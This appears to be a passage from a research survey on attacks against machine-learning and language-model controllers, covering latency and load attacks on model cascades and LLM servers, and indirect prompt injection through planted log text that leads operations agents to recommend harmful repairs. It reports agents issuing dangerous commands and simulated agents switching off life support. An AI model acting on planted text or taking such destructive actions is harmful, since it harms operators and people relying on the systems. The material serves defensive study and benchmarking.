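Now suppose the service still receives 100 requests a second, but 10 of them come from an attacker who gets all of them forwarded. The other 90 still produce 9 forwarded requests, so 19 arrive at the server each second and the queue grows by 4 a second without limit. After a minute, 240 requests are waiting and a new one waits 16 seconds.

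| Attacker's requests per second | Arrivals at the server per second | Mean time at the server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 12.7 | 0.43 s |
| 5 | 14.5 | 2 s |
| 6 | 15.4 | Grows without limit |

The tipping point is the attacker's share of all requests at which arrivals equal the service rate:

$$\varphi^* = \frac{\mu/\Lambda - q_b}{q_a - q_b}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the total request rate, and $q_b$ and $q_a$ are the fractions of ordinary and malicious requests that the small model forwards. In the example, $\varphi^* = (0.15 - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1)$, or 5.6%.

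The model assumes that requests arrive independently at random, service times follow an exponential distribution, and one server handles one request at a time. It also assumes that the queue has unlimited room, nobody gives up waiting, and the operator adds no servers. The 0.2-second figure depends on the assumptions about randomness, but the tipping point doesn't, because any server falls behind when work arrives faster than it can handle.

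### GateDrain: making a model unsure

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on EdgeBoost, a published image-recognition system with this design. A small model on a local device takes 1.3 milliseconds per image, and a large model on a cloud server takes 27.4 milliseconds. The small model gives each of 100 possible labels a probability. If the gap between the two highest probabilities is below 0.72, the device forwards the image to the cloud.

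The device forwards 46% of ordinary images to the cloud, and the whole system is right 89.8% of the time. The cloud model alone is right 90.8% of the time and the small model alone 74.3%. Compared with sending every image to the cloud, the gate therefore cuts the cloud's work by more than half and lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

The attack uses projected gradient descent to shrink the gap. If the top two probabilities change from 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.80 and 0.15, the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.65 and the device forwards the image, although its best guess is the same. Changes of at most 8/255 per pixel raised the share of forwarded images from 46.3% to 99.9%. Attackers with less knowledge also did well:

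| Attacker | What the attacker uses | Images forwarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | The small model's parameters | 99.9% |
| Decision-only | Whether each test image was forwarded, up to 31 per image | 88.5% |
| Universal | One precomputed change for every image | 78.8% |
| Surrogate | A similar model | 69.4% |

The decision-only attacker could probably tell from the response time whether the device had forwarded an image, but nobody has tested this over a real network.

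An attacker who is free to choose the images needs none of these methods. About 46% of ordinary images go to the cloud anyway, so the chance that at least one of eight random images does is $1 - 0.54^8$, or 99.3%, and the attacker can submit that one. Someone who controls the local device can skip the gate and send everything to the cloud, which is even simpler. The gradient attack therefore matters mainly when the operator owns the device and the attacker can alter a prescribed image but not replace it.

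To measure the harm to other users, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues simulated the cloud queue, using service times measured on a real graphics processor. The simulated server handled about 36.5 requests a second and had room for 64 requests. They kept total traffic at 50 requests a second and varied the attacker's share. Without an attack, 99% of legitimate forwarded requests finished within 165 milliseconds. This 99th-percentile delay rose to 834 milliseconds when the attacker sent 40% of the traffic and to 1,738 milliseconds when the attacker sent half.

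Increasing the attacker's share further barely raised the delay, because the server rejected new requests once its queue held 64. A full queue takes $64 \times 27.4$ milliseconds, or 1.75 seconds, to clear.

The attacker had to send half of all traffic to bring EdgeBoost to the tipping point, compared with 5.6% in the worked example. This is partly because the two systems normally forward different fractions of their requests, $q_b$. If all of an attacker's requests are forwarded, each puts $1/q_b$ times the normal average load on the server, which is 2.2 times for EdgeBoost and 10 times in the example. A better small model forwards fewer requests, but if the operator therefore buys a smaller server, each malicious request uses a larger share of its capacity.

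Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues stress that the tenfold rise in delay is specific to this set-up. The delay rose only 1.6-fold at 30 requests a second and 2.7-fold at 40. With other arrival patterns at 50 a second, the rise ranged from 2.3-fold to 12.8-fold. The simulation had one server, no network delay and no way to add capacity.

### Limits on each sender and on all of them together

Cleaning up the images before they reached the small model did not work. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tried 12 methods, including compression, blurring and added noise. An attacker who adapted to each method still got at least 99.8% of images forwarded.

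Their own defence limits the cloud's work without trying to recognise an attack. Each sender has a token bucket that holds up to five tokens and gains 0.69 a second, and every forwarded request uses one. A sender can therefore get at most $5 + 0.69 \times 60$, or about 46, requests into the cloud in a minute. But an attacker with 250 identities could get about 11,600 requests in during that minute, when the server can handle only 2,190.

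A second bucket, shared by all unauthenticated senders, holds 20 tokens and gains 14.95 a second. It admits at most 917 requests a minute, however many identities the attacker creates. Requests from authenticated users also go to the front of the queue, and unauthenticated requests can enter only while fewer than 32 of the 64 places are taken. A user whose request is rejected gets the small model's answer.

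The table shows a flood in which 25 attackers used 250 identities to force 25 requests a second into the cloud. The delays are 99th percentiles for legitimate requests that the server accepted.

| Defence | Delay, authenticated users | Delay, all legitimate users | Malicious share of cloud work | Legitimate unauthenticated requests rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 68% | 0.8% |
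| Per-sender buckets only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 69% | 1.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 68% | 0.8% |
| Everything except the shared bucket | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 69% | 2.8% |
| Everything | 72 ms | 85 ms | 59% | 52.1% |

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues then let attackers who knew the defence vary the number of identities, their sending rates and their timing. In the tested settings, the 99th-percentile delay for authenticated users stayed under 90 milliseconds and the malicious share never exceeded 59%.

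The 59% malicious share of the cloud's work depends on the size of the attack. Unauthenticated senders tried to forward 31 requests a second, 25 of them malicious, and the shared bucket admitted about 15. The bucket doesn't distinguish malicious requests from legitimate ones, so it admitted about 48% of each, or 12 malicious and 3 legitimate requests a second. Authenticated users added 5.5, so 12 of the 20.5 requests were malicious. By the same arithmetic, doubling the malicious requests would raise their share of the cloud's work to 65%, and the bucket would reject 73% of legitimate unauthenticated requests instead of 52%. The tests never went above about 25 malicious requests a second.

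The defence also replaces some of the delay with wrong answers. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues estimate that accuracy for all legitimate users would fall from 89.7% to 85.5%, because so many would get the small model's answer. Most of the defence's effect comes from the shared bucket, which on its own kept the delay for authenticated users to 97 milliseconds and rejected almost the same share of legitimate requests as the full defence. The priority rule matters more if the operator loosens the cap. At 32 tokens a second, the delay for authenticated users was 1,623 milliseconds with the bucket alone and 76 with the full defence. The defence does not cover an attacker with stolen credentials. Per-sender limits also require an accurate count for every sender, and the flow detectors that Da Dalt and Perrig attacked could not keep one.

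### When a slower model becomes a system failure

Most studies of latency attacks report only how much slower the model became. Gu and colleagues, in their survey of these attacks, work out when that matters to the whole system. Suppose a system normally takes time $T$, one stage accounts for a fraction $f$ of it, and an attack makes that stage $A$ times slower. If the stages run one after another, the total grows by a factor of $1 + f(A-1)$, and the system misses a deadline $D$ only if

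$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{f}.$$

If the stage normally takes 5% of the time and the deadline is twice the normal total, the attack has to slow the stage more than 21-fold.

The formula covers the first two of the survey's six conditions, and the other four depend on the system around the model. The last column applies them to GateDrain.

| Condition | Example from the survey | In GateDrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
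| Share of the critical path | An attack called SlowTrack made object tracking 454 times slower, but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower | The cloud stage takes nearly all of a forwarded request's time |
| Slack | A milder attack on tracking caused a measurable slowdown but missed no 33-millisecond deadlines | The server normally runs at 63% of capacity |
| Existing caps | Limits in one multi-model system left a choice between collapsing throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data | The queue holds 64 requests, and the server rejects the rest |
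| Accumulation | False objects stayed in a tracker's memory, which grew from about 20 tracks to 1,678 | Unfinished requests stay in the queue |
| Shared resources | Pressure on a shared server's memory delayed other customers | Every user depends on one server |
| Fallback | A driving system under the SlowTrack attack crashed in about 95% of tests, whereas one that stopped safely would only have lost service | Rejected users get the small model's answer |

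For a learned controller, the deadline is usually the time between decisions. The traffic-light controller in Cologne decides every ten seconds, so even a very large slowdown in its small network would probably go unnoticed. Sage decides every 10 milliseconds, so it can tolerate much less delay. Both are hard to slow down through their inputs, because a neural network of fixed size does roughly the same arithmetic for every input. Latency attacks mostly need a model whose workload varies with the input, such as one that stops early on easy inputs or one that generates text until it produces a stop token.

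### Where the cap sits

Limiting the work that enters a stage can protect that stage, while limiting the results that leave it may protect only the next one. An object detector, for example, first proposes many boxes that might contain an object, then compares overlapping boxes and removes duplicates. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that raised the number of proposals from 101 to about 19,000. If the detector compared every pair, the number of comparisons would rise from about 5,000 to 180 million.

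Capping the final list at 300 objects saves no comparison time in common software, which applies the cap after it has finished the comparisons. A cap of 300 on the proposals would limit the comparisons to about 45,000. Another study in the survey lowered the cap on final objects to 10, and the detector under attack then reported 6 to 8 objects instead of 152 to 300. This is evidence of less work only for the software that receives the list.

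TrackShield, a defence for object tracking, limits the number of objects before the computationally intensive matching step. Under the SlowTrack attack, this limit alone cut tracking time from 140 milliseconds to 12.6. In a different tracker, the limit didn't cover an earlier step that identifies each object, and that step still took 10.85 of the total 10.94 seconds.

GateDrain's token buckets sit between the gate and the cloud server for the same reason. A limit before the gate would also count requests that the small model answers itself. In the worked example, 100 requests a second at the gate could become anywhere from 10 to 100 a second at the server, depending on who sends them.

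Every cap also blocks some legitimate work, such as processing real objects in a crowded street. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker can stay under the cap at each stage and still overload the whole system. They found no defence shown to limit an attack from end to end.

### Controllers that waste or remove capacity

Salmi and Bogucka's attack, which alters computing jobs so that they go to machines too small for them, causes an overload without adding jobs. The target system uses *k*-means, a method that groups jobs around central points, here by five features: computing operations, storage operations, data size, tolerated delay and tolerated error rate. Each group's machine has to serve the group's central point in time. Leaving out some weights, the condition is

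$$\frac{\text{computing needed}}{\text{computing speed}} + \frac{\text{storage operations}}{\text{storage speed}} + \frac{\text{data size}}{\text{link speed}} \le \text{tolerated delay}.$$

This condition applies to the central point, so a heavy job in a light group doesn't violate it. Suppose a job needs 8 billion operations within three seconds. A machine that does 4 billion a second finishes in two seconds, but one that does 1 billion a second takes eight. Altered jobs also shift the boundaries of later groups, so unaltered jobs can end up on the slower machine too. Salmi and Bogucka report that adversarial training kept the system stable in simulation.

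A defence can also reduce capacity itself. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that adjusts how many copies of a web server may run, normally up to five. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, looks for senders that are scanning the site for pages such as "admin" and "login", and the system redirects them to a decoy server. If attacks exceed a set share of recent traffic, the system also cuts the maximum from five copies to one, to avoid paying for extra servers during an attack.

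The test load needed all five copies. Each figure in the table is the average number of server errors over three runs of 200,000 requests.

| Attack traffic | Period the detector looked at | Errors when the cut triggered | Errors when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 5 minutes | 1,434 | 489 |
| 3% | 5 minutes | 1,716 | 612 |
| 3% | 1 minute | 1,689 | 413 |

The cut roughly tripled or quadrupled the errors, although they still affected less than 1% of requests. The error count excludes users who gave up waiting, whose number also rose. The cut was largely unnecessary because the system had already redirected the scanners. The detector was nearly always right about which requests were scans, so the harm came from the response to a correct alarm. The same risk arises when language-model agents repair infrastructure.

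Chan and colleagues present the system as a defence and conclude that operators must choose the threshold carefully. They did not test an attacker who triggers the cut deliberately, but this looks easy. The test traffic ran at 400 to 600 requests a second, so with the threshold at 1%, about five harmless scans a second from fresh addresses would trigger the cut. In the test with the five-minute period, the second check still found too many attacks and kept the maximum at one.

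Autoscalers without any machine learning can also misread their measurements. Park (2026), in *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities*, applied simple rules to measurements from real cloud servers during faults and denial-of-service attacks. One rule sets the number of copies to

$$\left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{highest recent usage}}{\text{target usage}} \right\rceil.$$

With four copies and a target load of 50%, one spike to 100% doubles the number of copies to eight. Another rule, which set the size of each machine, responded to a flood of web requests or a disk fault by adding capacity, in the worst case setting it over 140% higher than necessary.

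A network fault had the opposite effect. Each server spent more time waiting for data, so its processor looked idle, and the rule set capacity 16.7% too low. Someone who can delay packets might be able to cause this deliberately, though Park tested only a simulated fault. Park calculated the autoscaler's output without changing the servers, so the experiment doesn't show how users would have been affected.

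### Long answers and full memory in language-model servers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a marker that ends the answer. Output-length attacks use prompts that delay this marker. Each token requires another step of computation, so longer answers require more computation. A maximum answer length limits both the output and the computation needed to produce it, but not the computation needed to read the prompt. An instruction to be brief does not guarantee a limit, because the model may not follow it and the attacker may be able to remove it. Detecting the prompts is also unreliable. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that evaded three kinds of detector more than 98% of the time.

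However, long answers do not necessarily delay other users. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested an eight-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were malicious, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token of their answers. Later tokens came about 7% more slowly.

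The reason is continuous batching. The server works on several answers at once, 16 in this test, and starts a new one as soon as any finishes, instead of waiting for the whole batch. An endless answer occupies one place, and the other 15 remain available to other users. Wang and colleagues prove that a single long answer adds almost nothing to other users' average wait, as long as the server has free places and memory.

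The *Fill and Squeeze* attack uses up a language-model server's memory, which holds intermediate results for every token of every unfinished answer. The attacker first fills this memory with long answers. By default, vLLM starts requests in order of arrival, so if the next one doesn't fit in memory, all the requests behind it wait too. The attacker then sends short requests that push the server just over its limit. The server has to interrupt an answer and later recompute or reload that answer's stored results, which can take far more work than the short request did. To time the short requests, the attacker measures the pauses between tokens in the answers it receives, which lengthen as the memory fills.

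The table gives the average wait for the first token, in seconds. ExtendAttack is an existing output-length attack.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack at fixed intervals | ExtendAttack timed by *Fill and Squeeze* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.08 | 13.29 | 16.08 |

These results show that Wang and colleagues' conclusion that output-length attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers holds only under some conditions. Without special timing, ExtendAttack made users of two of the models wait more than ten seconds. The server was interrupting answers in those runs, which suggests that its memory was already full. Long answers seem to do little harm until memory runs out, when they do a great deal. Good timing made a large difference for Qwen3-8B, where it also halved the attacker's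 cost to $0.42, but a small difference for the DeepSeek model.

The results come from open models run on the researchers' own machines, with no memory quota for each customer. The attacker also trained its memory estimator on matching hardware, which a customer of a commercial service might not be able to identify. Ordinary traffic helps the attacker by filling part of the memory, and it cut the cost of the attack by about 40% at busy times. Spreading the model over four processors instead of two reduced the delay considerably, and using eight neutralised the attack.

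Wang and colleagues also discuss countermeasures with less overhead, but leave a larger evaluation to future work. The server could let small requests go ahead of one that doesn't fit, which would remove most of the wait for a first token. It could release text in larger blocks so that the attacker can't measure the pauses between tokens. A memory quota would stop a customer from filling the store alone, but the operator would have to apply it to each person or company rather than each account, because an attacker could otherwise open more accounts.

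## Language-model agents that run computer infrastructure

A language model can also be the controller. An operations agent is a program built around a language model that looks after computer systems. It reads measurements, diagnoses faults, and either repairs them or tells an engineer how to. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of the field by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), describes a typical job in which a service slows down just after a routine software update. The agent looks up what changed, searches the logs and measurements, and proposes a fix, such as undoing the update or sending traffic elsewhere.

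Some agents can only read, others can also propose changes, and a few can carry them out. The survey finds fairly strong evidence that agents can help with reading and diagnosis, but much less evidence that they can help by changing a system themselves.

### How a stranger's words get into the logs

An agent works from telemetry, which consists of logs, metrics and traces. Logs are text records of events, metrics are numbers measured over time, and traces record the path of one request through the services that handle it. To help engineers find the cause of an error, software often copies part of the user's request into the error record. For example, if someone requests a web page that doesn't exist, the log typically records the address they typed.

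Anyone who can use a public website can write text that the agent may later read, without a password or a break-in. The same is true of cloud storage, because providers record file names and browser descriptions exactly as the client sent them (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026, *Agentic Cloud Decoys*). An attacker can often start the agent too, because many monitoring systems raise an alert when errors exceed a threshold, and the attacker's failed requests count as errors.

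### A false diagnosis

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues built an attack on this channel. Their program sends a public website requests that are likely to fail, with planted text in the parts that the site may log. The text offers a plausible but false cause for the errors and, without ordering the agent to do anything, recommends a repair that would weaken the system: installing software from the attacker's source, going back to a version with known flaws, or loosening a security setting. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the system or the agent.

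The researchers tested the attack on three simulated services (a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site), using two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. An alert started the agent when the site produced more than 100 errors in a minute. Another language model judged whether each attack succeeded, meaning that the agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair. The researchers checked 20 of these judgments and found no mistakes, although 20 correct judgments are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

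The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 runs (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). The lowest success rate for any combination of model and agent design was 82%, for GPT-4.1 in a design that supervises its own workflow.

The form of the planted text seems to matter more than the amount. At the hotel site, 22% of the attacker's requests left text in the telemetry, compared with 5.5% at the shop, but the attack succeeded less often (82% against 92%). The hotel site recorded only web addresses, whose encoding garbled the planted text.

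Pasquini and colleagues tried ten stock prompt-injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and in about half the runs the agent recognised an attack and proposed countermeasures. Two products that detect prompt injections, from Microsoft and Meta, missed every false diagnosis, and a third, DataSentinel, caught 15%. Such detectors are trained to spot attempts to take over a model, and a log line about outdated software contains little that resembles one.

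The 90% figure comes from services that had no real fault. The attacker's own requests caused the errors that the agent was investigating, so the planted text was probably the only explicit explanation available. During a real outage, the agent would also find true evidence, which might outweigh the false explanation or make it more believable. When the agent ran on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against the hardest combination.

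### What changes when the input is a sentence

A language model receives its task, the logs and anything planted in them as one stream of text, and has to infer which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore use planted text to give the model a new task, which is called indirect prompt injection. A false vehicle count can mislead a traffic-light controller, but it can't change the controller's task.

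Training a model to ignore orders found in data would not be enough, however, because a false diagnosis is false data, like the false queue in Cologne, rather than an order. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested GPT-based data-analysis agents by corrupting the results their tools returned. The agents completed 92% to 99% of tasks when the tools' results were correct, and 59% to 67% when they were corrupted.

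Sentences also have no useful attack budget. The mask $m$ carries over well because an operator can list the fields that outsiders can write to, but the feasible set $C$ does not. A 100-character limit on a field still leaves enough room to name a harmful repair, and adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a whole record. The proof that small enough changes could not alter Pensieve's decision has no obvious counterpart here.

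The set of possible actions is also open-ended. The Cologne controller could only choose among eight phases, so the worst it could do was give the wrong road a green light. An agent with command-line access can do anything its account permits, so the damage it can cause depends on those permissions.

A language model's general knowledge makes a false story credible. Returning to an older version is a common way to fix a fault, and it was the most successful of the three harmful repairs, at 93% compared with 88% for each of the others. The agents also added supporting details themselves. In one run, the agent's report included the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, so an engineer reading it would see accurate internal details supporting a false conclusion. The same knowledge can also help the defender. Pasquini and colleagues think GPT-4.1 did better because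 it more often noticed that a repair recommendation did not belong in a log entry.

### Tests on newer models

The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from August 2024 and April 2025. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) reports a similar test on eight models, some of them newer. Shah wrote 32 attacks, placed them in cloud logs and similar records, and ran each one five times per model. The agents could issue any command, but the test software intercepted them all instead of running them. The table shows five of the models. Its last column comes from ten harmless records, also run five times each.

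| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Newer models clearly did better, but the two in the last rows still issued dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attacks and none on the harmless records, so the planted text probably affected it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, so an operator would have reason to restrict it even if no attacker existed.

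Sonnet's result of zero successful attacks in 160 runs is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the five runs of each attack tend to have the same outcome, the test is closer to 32 independent trials, and zero successes in 32 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. Shah wrote the attacks by hand and did not adapt them to any model.

Adding an instruction not to carry out repairs cut the rate at which models issued the planted command to 2% or less for every model except Llama, which still issued it in 30% of runs. Microsoft's scanner detected one of the 32 attacks in the logs and Google's detected none, although both detected the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log format.

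An attack can do harm without taking control of the agent. In *INFUSE* (2026), a broader test of indirect prompt injection, attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the model's success at the user's real task fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. A similar fall in an operations agent's success would leave more outages unrepaired.

### Success per attempt and success per attacker

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the largest public measurement, from a competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen, but none of the settings described involved repairing infrastructure. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, kept the agent's final answer from revealing it.

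Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants could see the whole conversation, the exact action they had to cause and the agent's response, which a real attacker usually could not see. However, participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and only those could count as successes.

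A low rate per attempt says little about an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 3.4\%$, slightly above the competition's average, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is $1 - 0.966^{50}$, or about 82%. The chance is 22% at $p = 0.5\%$ and 99% at $p = 8.5\%$.

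Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the chance of success when some targets are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if participants spread their efforts evenly. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts a success in about 30 scenarios, but participants succeeded in only 13. Their successes were concentrated in the easier scenarios.

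The formula's estimate is too low when attackers learn from their failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with an automated attacker that revised its injection over up to 64 attempts. The third column below applies the formula to the fixed injection's success rate.

| Target | Fixed injection | Formula for 64 attempts | Measured within 64 adapted attempts |
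| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |

Fixed injections succeeded a quarter as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5, but adapted injections succeeded twice as often. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can therefore rank models in the wrong order. When the attacker aimed to change something beyond the agent's answer, adapted attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5. These figures are probably more relevant to an operations agent.

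Results also depend on how capable the attacker is. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and a limit of 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when weaker Gemini models ran the attack. When Argon was also the attacker, the target withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and 320 in 66%. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood 320 attempts in 1% of scenarios.

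These attacks tried to trigger harmless but irrelevant actions, and Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' external safeguards, so a deployed product might resist them better. The attackers also received a score after every attempt, whereas someone who plants text in a company's logs may never learn what the agent did with it, and each failure risks exposing the attack.

An attacker can avoid much of that risk by practising on a private copy of the same model, as attackers of numerical controllers practise on surrogates. Attacks don't always work a second time, but in the competition at least half of those that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model. Attacks also transferred between models, mostly from strong models to weak ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending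 on the model, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus. An operator can't conclude from a few suspicious log entries that the system is safe, because the attacker may have made the other attempts elsewhere.

### Limiting what the agent reads

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text from the telemetry. Before deployment, the operator runs the attack program on their own service with a harmless marker in place of the planted text, then searches the telemetry for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field that contains it. A language model writes a template for each kind of record, and from then on software replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors.

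This defence sets the outsiders' entries in the mask to zero, which avoids having to set a budget for a sentence. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. However, they didn't design new attacks against it. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adaptive attackers broke twelve published defences, raising attack success rates from near zero to over 90% in many cases.

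In tests, the defence reduced the agent's successes only slightly, from 18 to 17 across 12 fault scenarios with three runs each. But in five scenarios the agent failed every time with or without the defence, so no loss could be measured there. The faults were also ones where users' text hardly matters, such as a wrong port number. If a strangely formatted product name crashes a service, that name is the best clue, and the defence hides it from the agent, though engineers can still read the original logs.

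AIOpsShield can miss a field that the operator's search didn't reach, or a record too irregular for a template. It doesn't cover other inputs, such as a malicious tool. An attacker can also still cause real errors of their choosing, which the agent will count correctly. This environment perturbation might provoke a harmful repair without any planted words.

### Limiting what it may do, and who approves

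*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences for agents that manage networks. It uses 80 attack scenarios, each run on three small models for a total of 240 cases, in which tickets, alerts or logs contain false instructions or false claims of approval. It also tests some of the defences on 30 cases where a network change had actually been approved.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
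| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Marking the text as untrusted | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Blocking all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Checking each change against approval records | 0% | 100% |

The first three defences depend on the model's judgement, and they worked much less well against believable lies than against crude instructions. With a warning in the prompt, crude instructions caused unsafe actions in 13% of cases, while false approvals and similar claims caused them in 38%.

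The last defence is ordinary software outside the model. It allows a change only if a separate record, which the attacker can't edit, approves that exact change to that device at that time. No such record existed in the attack scenarios, so the zero attack success rate mainly confirms that the software follows its rule. This is still the right kind of protection because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. However, whoever creates the record can still be misled. If an engineer approves a change because the agent's diagnosis looks convincing, the record is genuine and the software allows the change.

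*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) combines all three kinds of limit in a design for Kubernetes. One component can only read logs, and it passes a summary of them to a planning component as quoted data. If the planner proposes restarting a live service, a gateway holds the command until the engineer on duty approves that exact command. The summary could still repeat a false diagnosis, so the design relies heavily on the engineer's judgment.

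Pasquini and colleagues designed their harmful repairs to look plausible to a human reviewer but didn't test them on any reviewers. An engineer who reads only the agent's report, or the same logs the agent read, has little chance of noticing a convincing lie. As with the smart meters in Xia's voltage check, approval is more reliable when it rests on evidence from another source, such as the software maker's release notes or an attempt to reproduce the fault on a test system.

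## Language-model operators of power grids and industrial plant

A wrong command to a power grid or a reactor can damage equipment or injure people before anyone reverses it, whereas an engineer can usually undo a bad repair to a website. All the attacks described here took place in simulators.

### A simulated reactor control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a nuclear control room run by five language-model agents. A senior operator has final authority, two others handle the reactor and the turbine, a field operator can take only minor actions, and a safety advisor reviews decisions.

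The simulator tracks 14 variables, such as coolant pressure and water level. At every step it classifies each of six critical safety functions as intact, degraded or lost. These functions include controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core. The attack succeeds and the run ends if the plant loses any one of them.

The attacker can only send messages, through four channels:

- notices and requests from outsiders, such as a regulator
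- messages from someone who claims to be a manager or maintenance worker
- advisories and revised procedures from a supplier
- output from a compromised auxiliary agent that the operators may consult

The attacker is another language model and has up to ten turns. After each turn, it gets feedback it can use to adapt its next message: whether the system blocked the last one, how many alarms are active and part of what the operators wrote.

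Some protections are always on. Software classifies each action by its type, the equipment and the state of the plant. It forbids some actions outright, such as bypassing a safety system, and sends high-impact ones to a set of rules that stands in for a human approver.

### Measuring harm to the plant instead of harmful text

Many earlier tests used a language model to judge whether another model's answer was harmful. The judging model can report harm where there was none, for example when an agent agrees to silence an alarm that the software won't let it silence. It can also miss harm, for example when five agents each write something reasonable while the core overheats. The judging model also reads the attacker's text, which might mislead it too. A measure calculated from the plant's state avoids these problems.

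Some tests instead count the actions an agent carries out. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, used a kitchen simulator that could confirm that a robot had shut a knife in a microwave. The simulator did not model fire or injury, so the researchers inferred the danger from the action.

Similar harmful actions can lead to very different outcomes. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put language models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. Genuine readings came with attached arguments that keeping the crew alive was not the agent's task. Agents switched off life-support equipment in 90 of 720 valid episodes, and crew members died in 47 of those 90. In 45 of the 90, the agent switched the equipment back on at least once. A test that stopped at the first harmful command would have scored all 90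 the same.

A state-based measure still covers only what the simulator models and the tester decides to count. In *NRT-Bench*, an attack that degrades a safety function without causing its loss doesn't count as successful. Half the configurations start with a small coolant leak, and in those a slow team might lose a safety function without any attacker. An assessor should therefore run the same scenario without attacks for comparison.

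### Which model did best

Lee and colleagues compared models in two ways, and the rankings differ. In the full test, the attacker generated new messages for each model. In the replay test, every model received the same 149 recorded attacks. The table gives the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function.

| Model in all five roles | New attacks for each model | Same recorded attacks |
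| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% |

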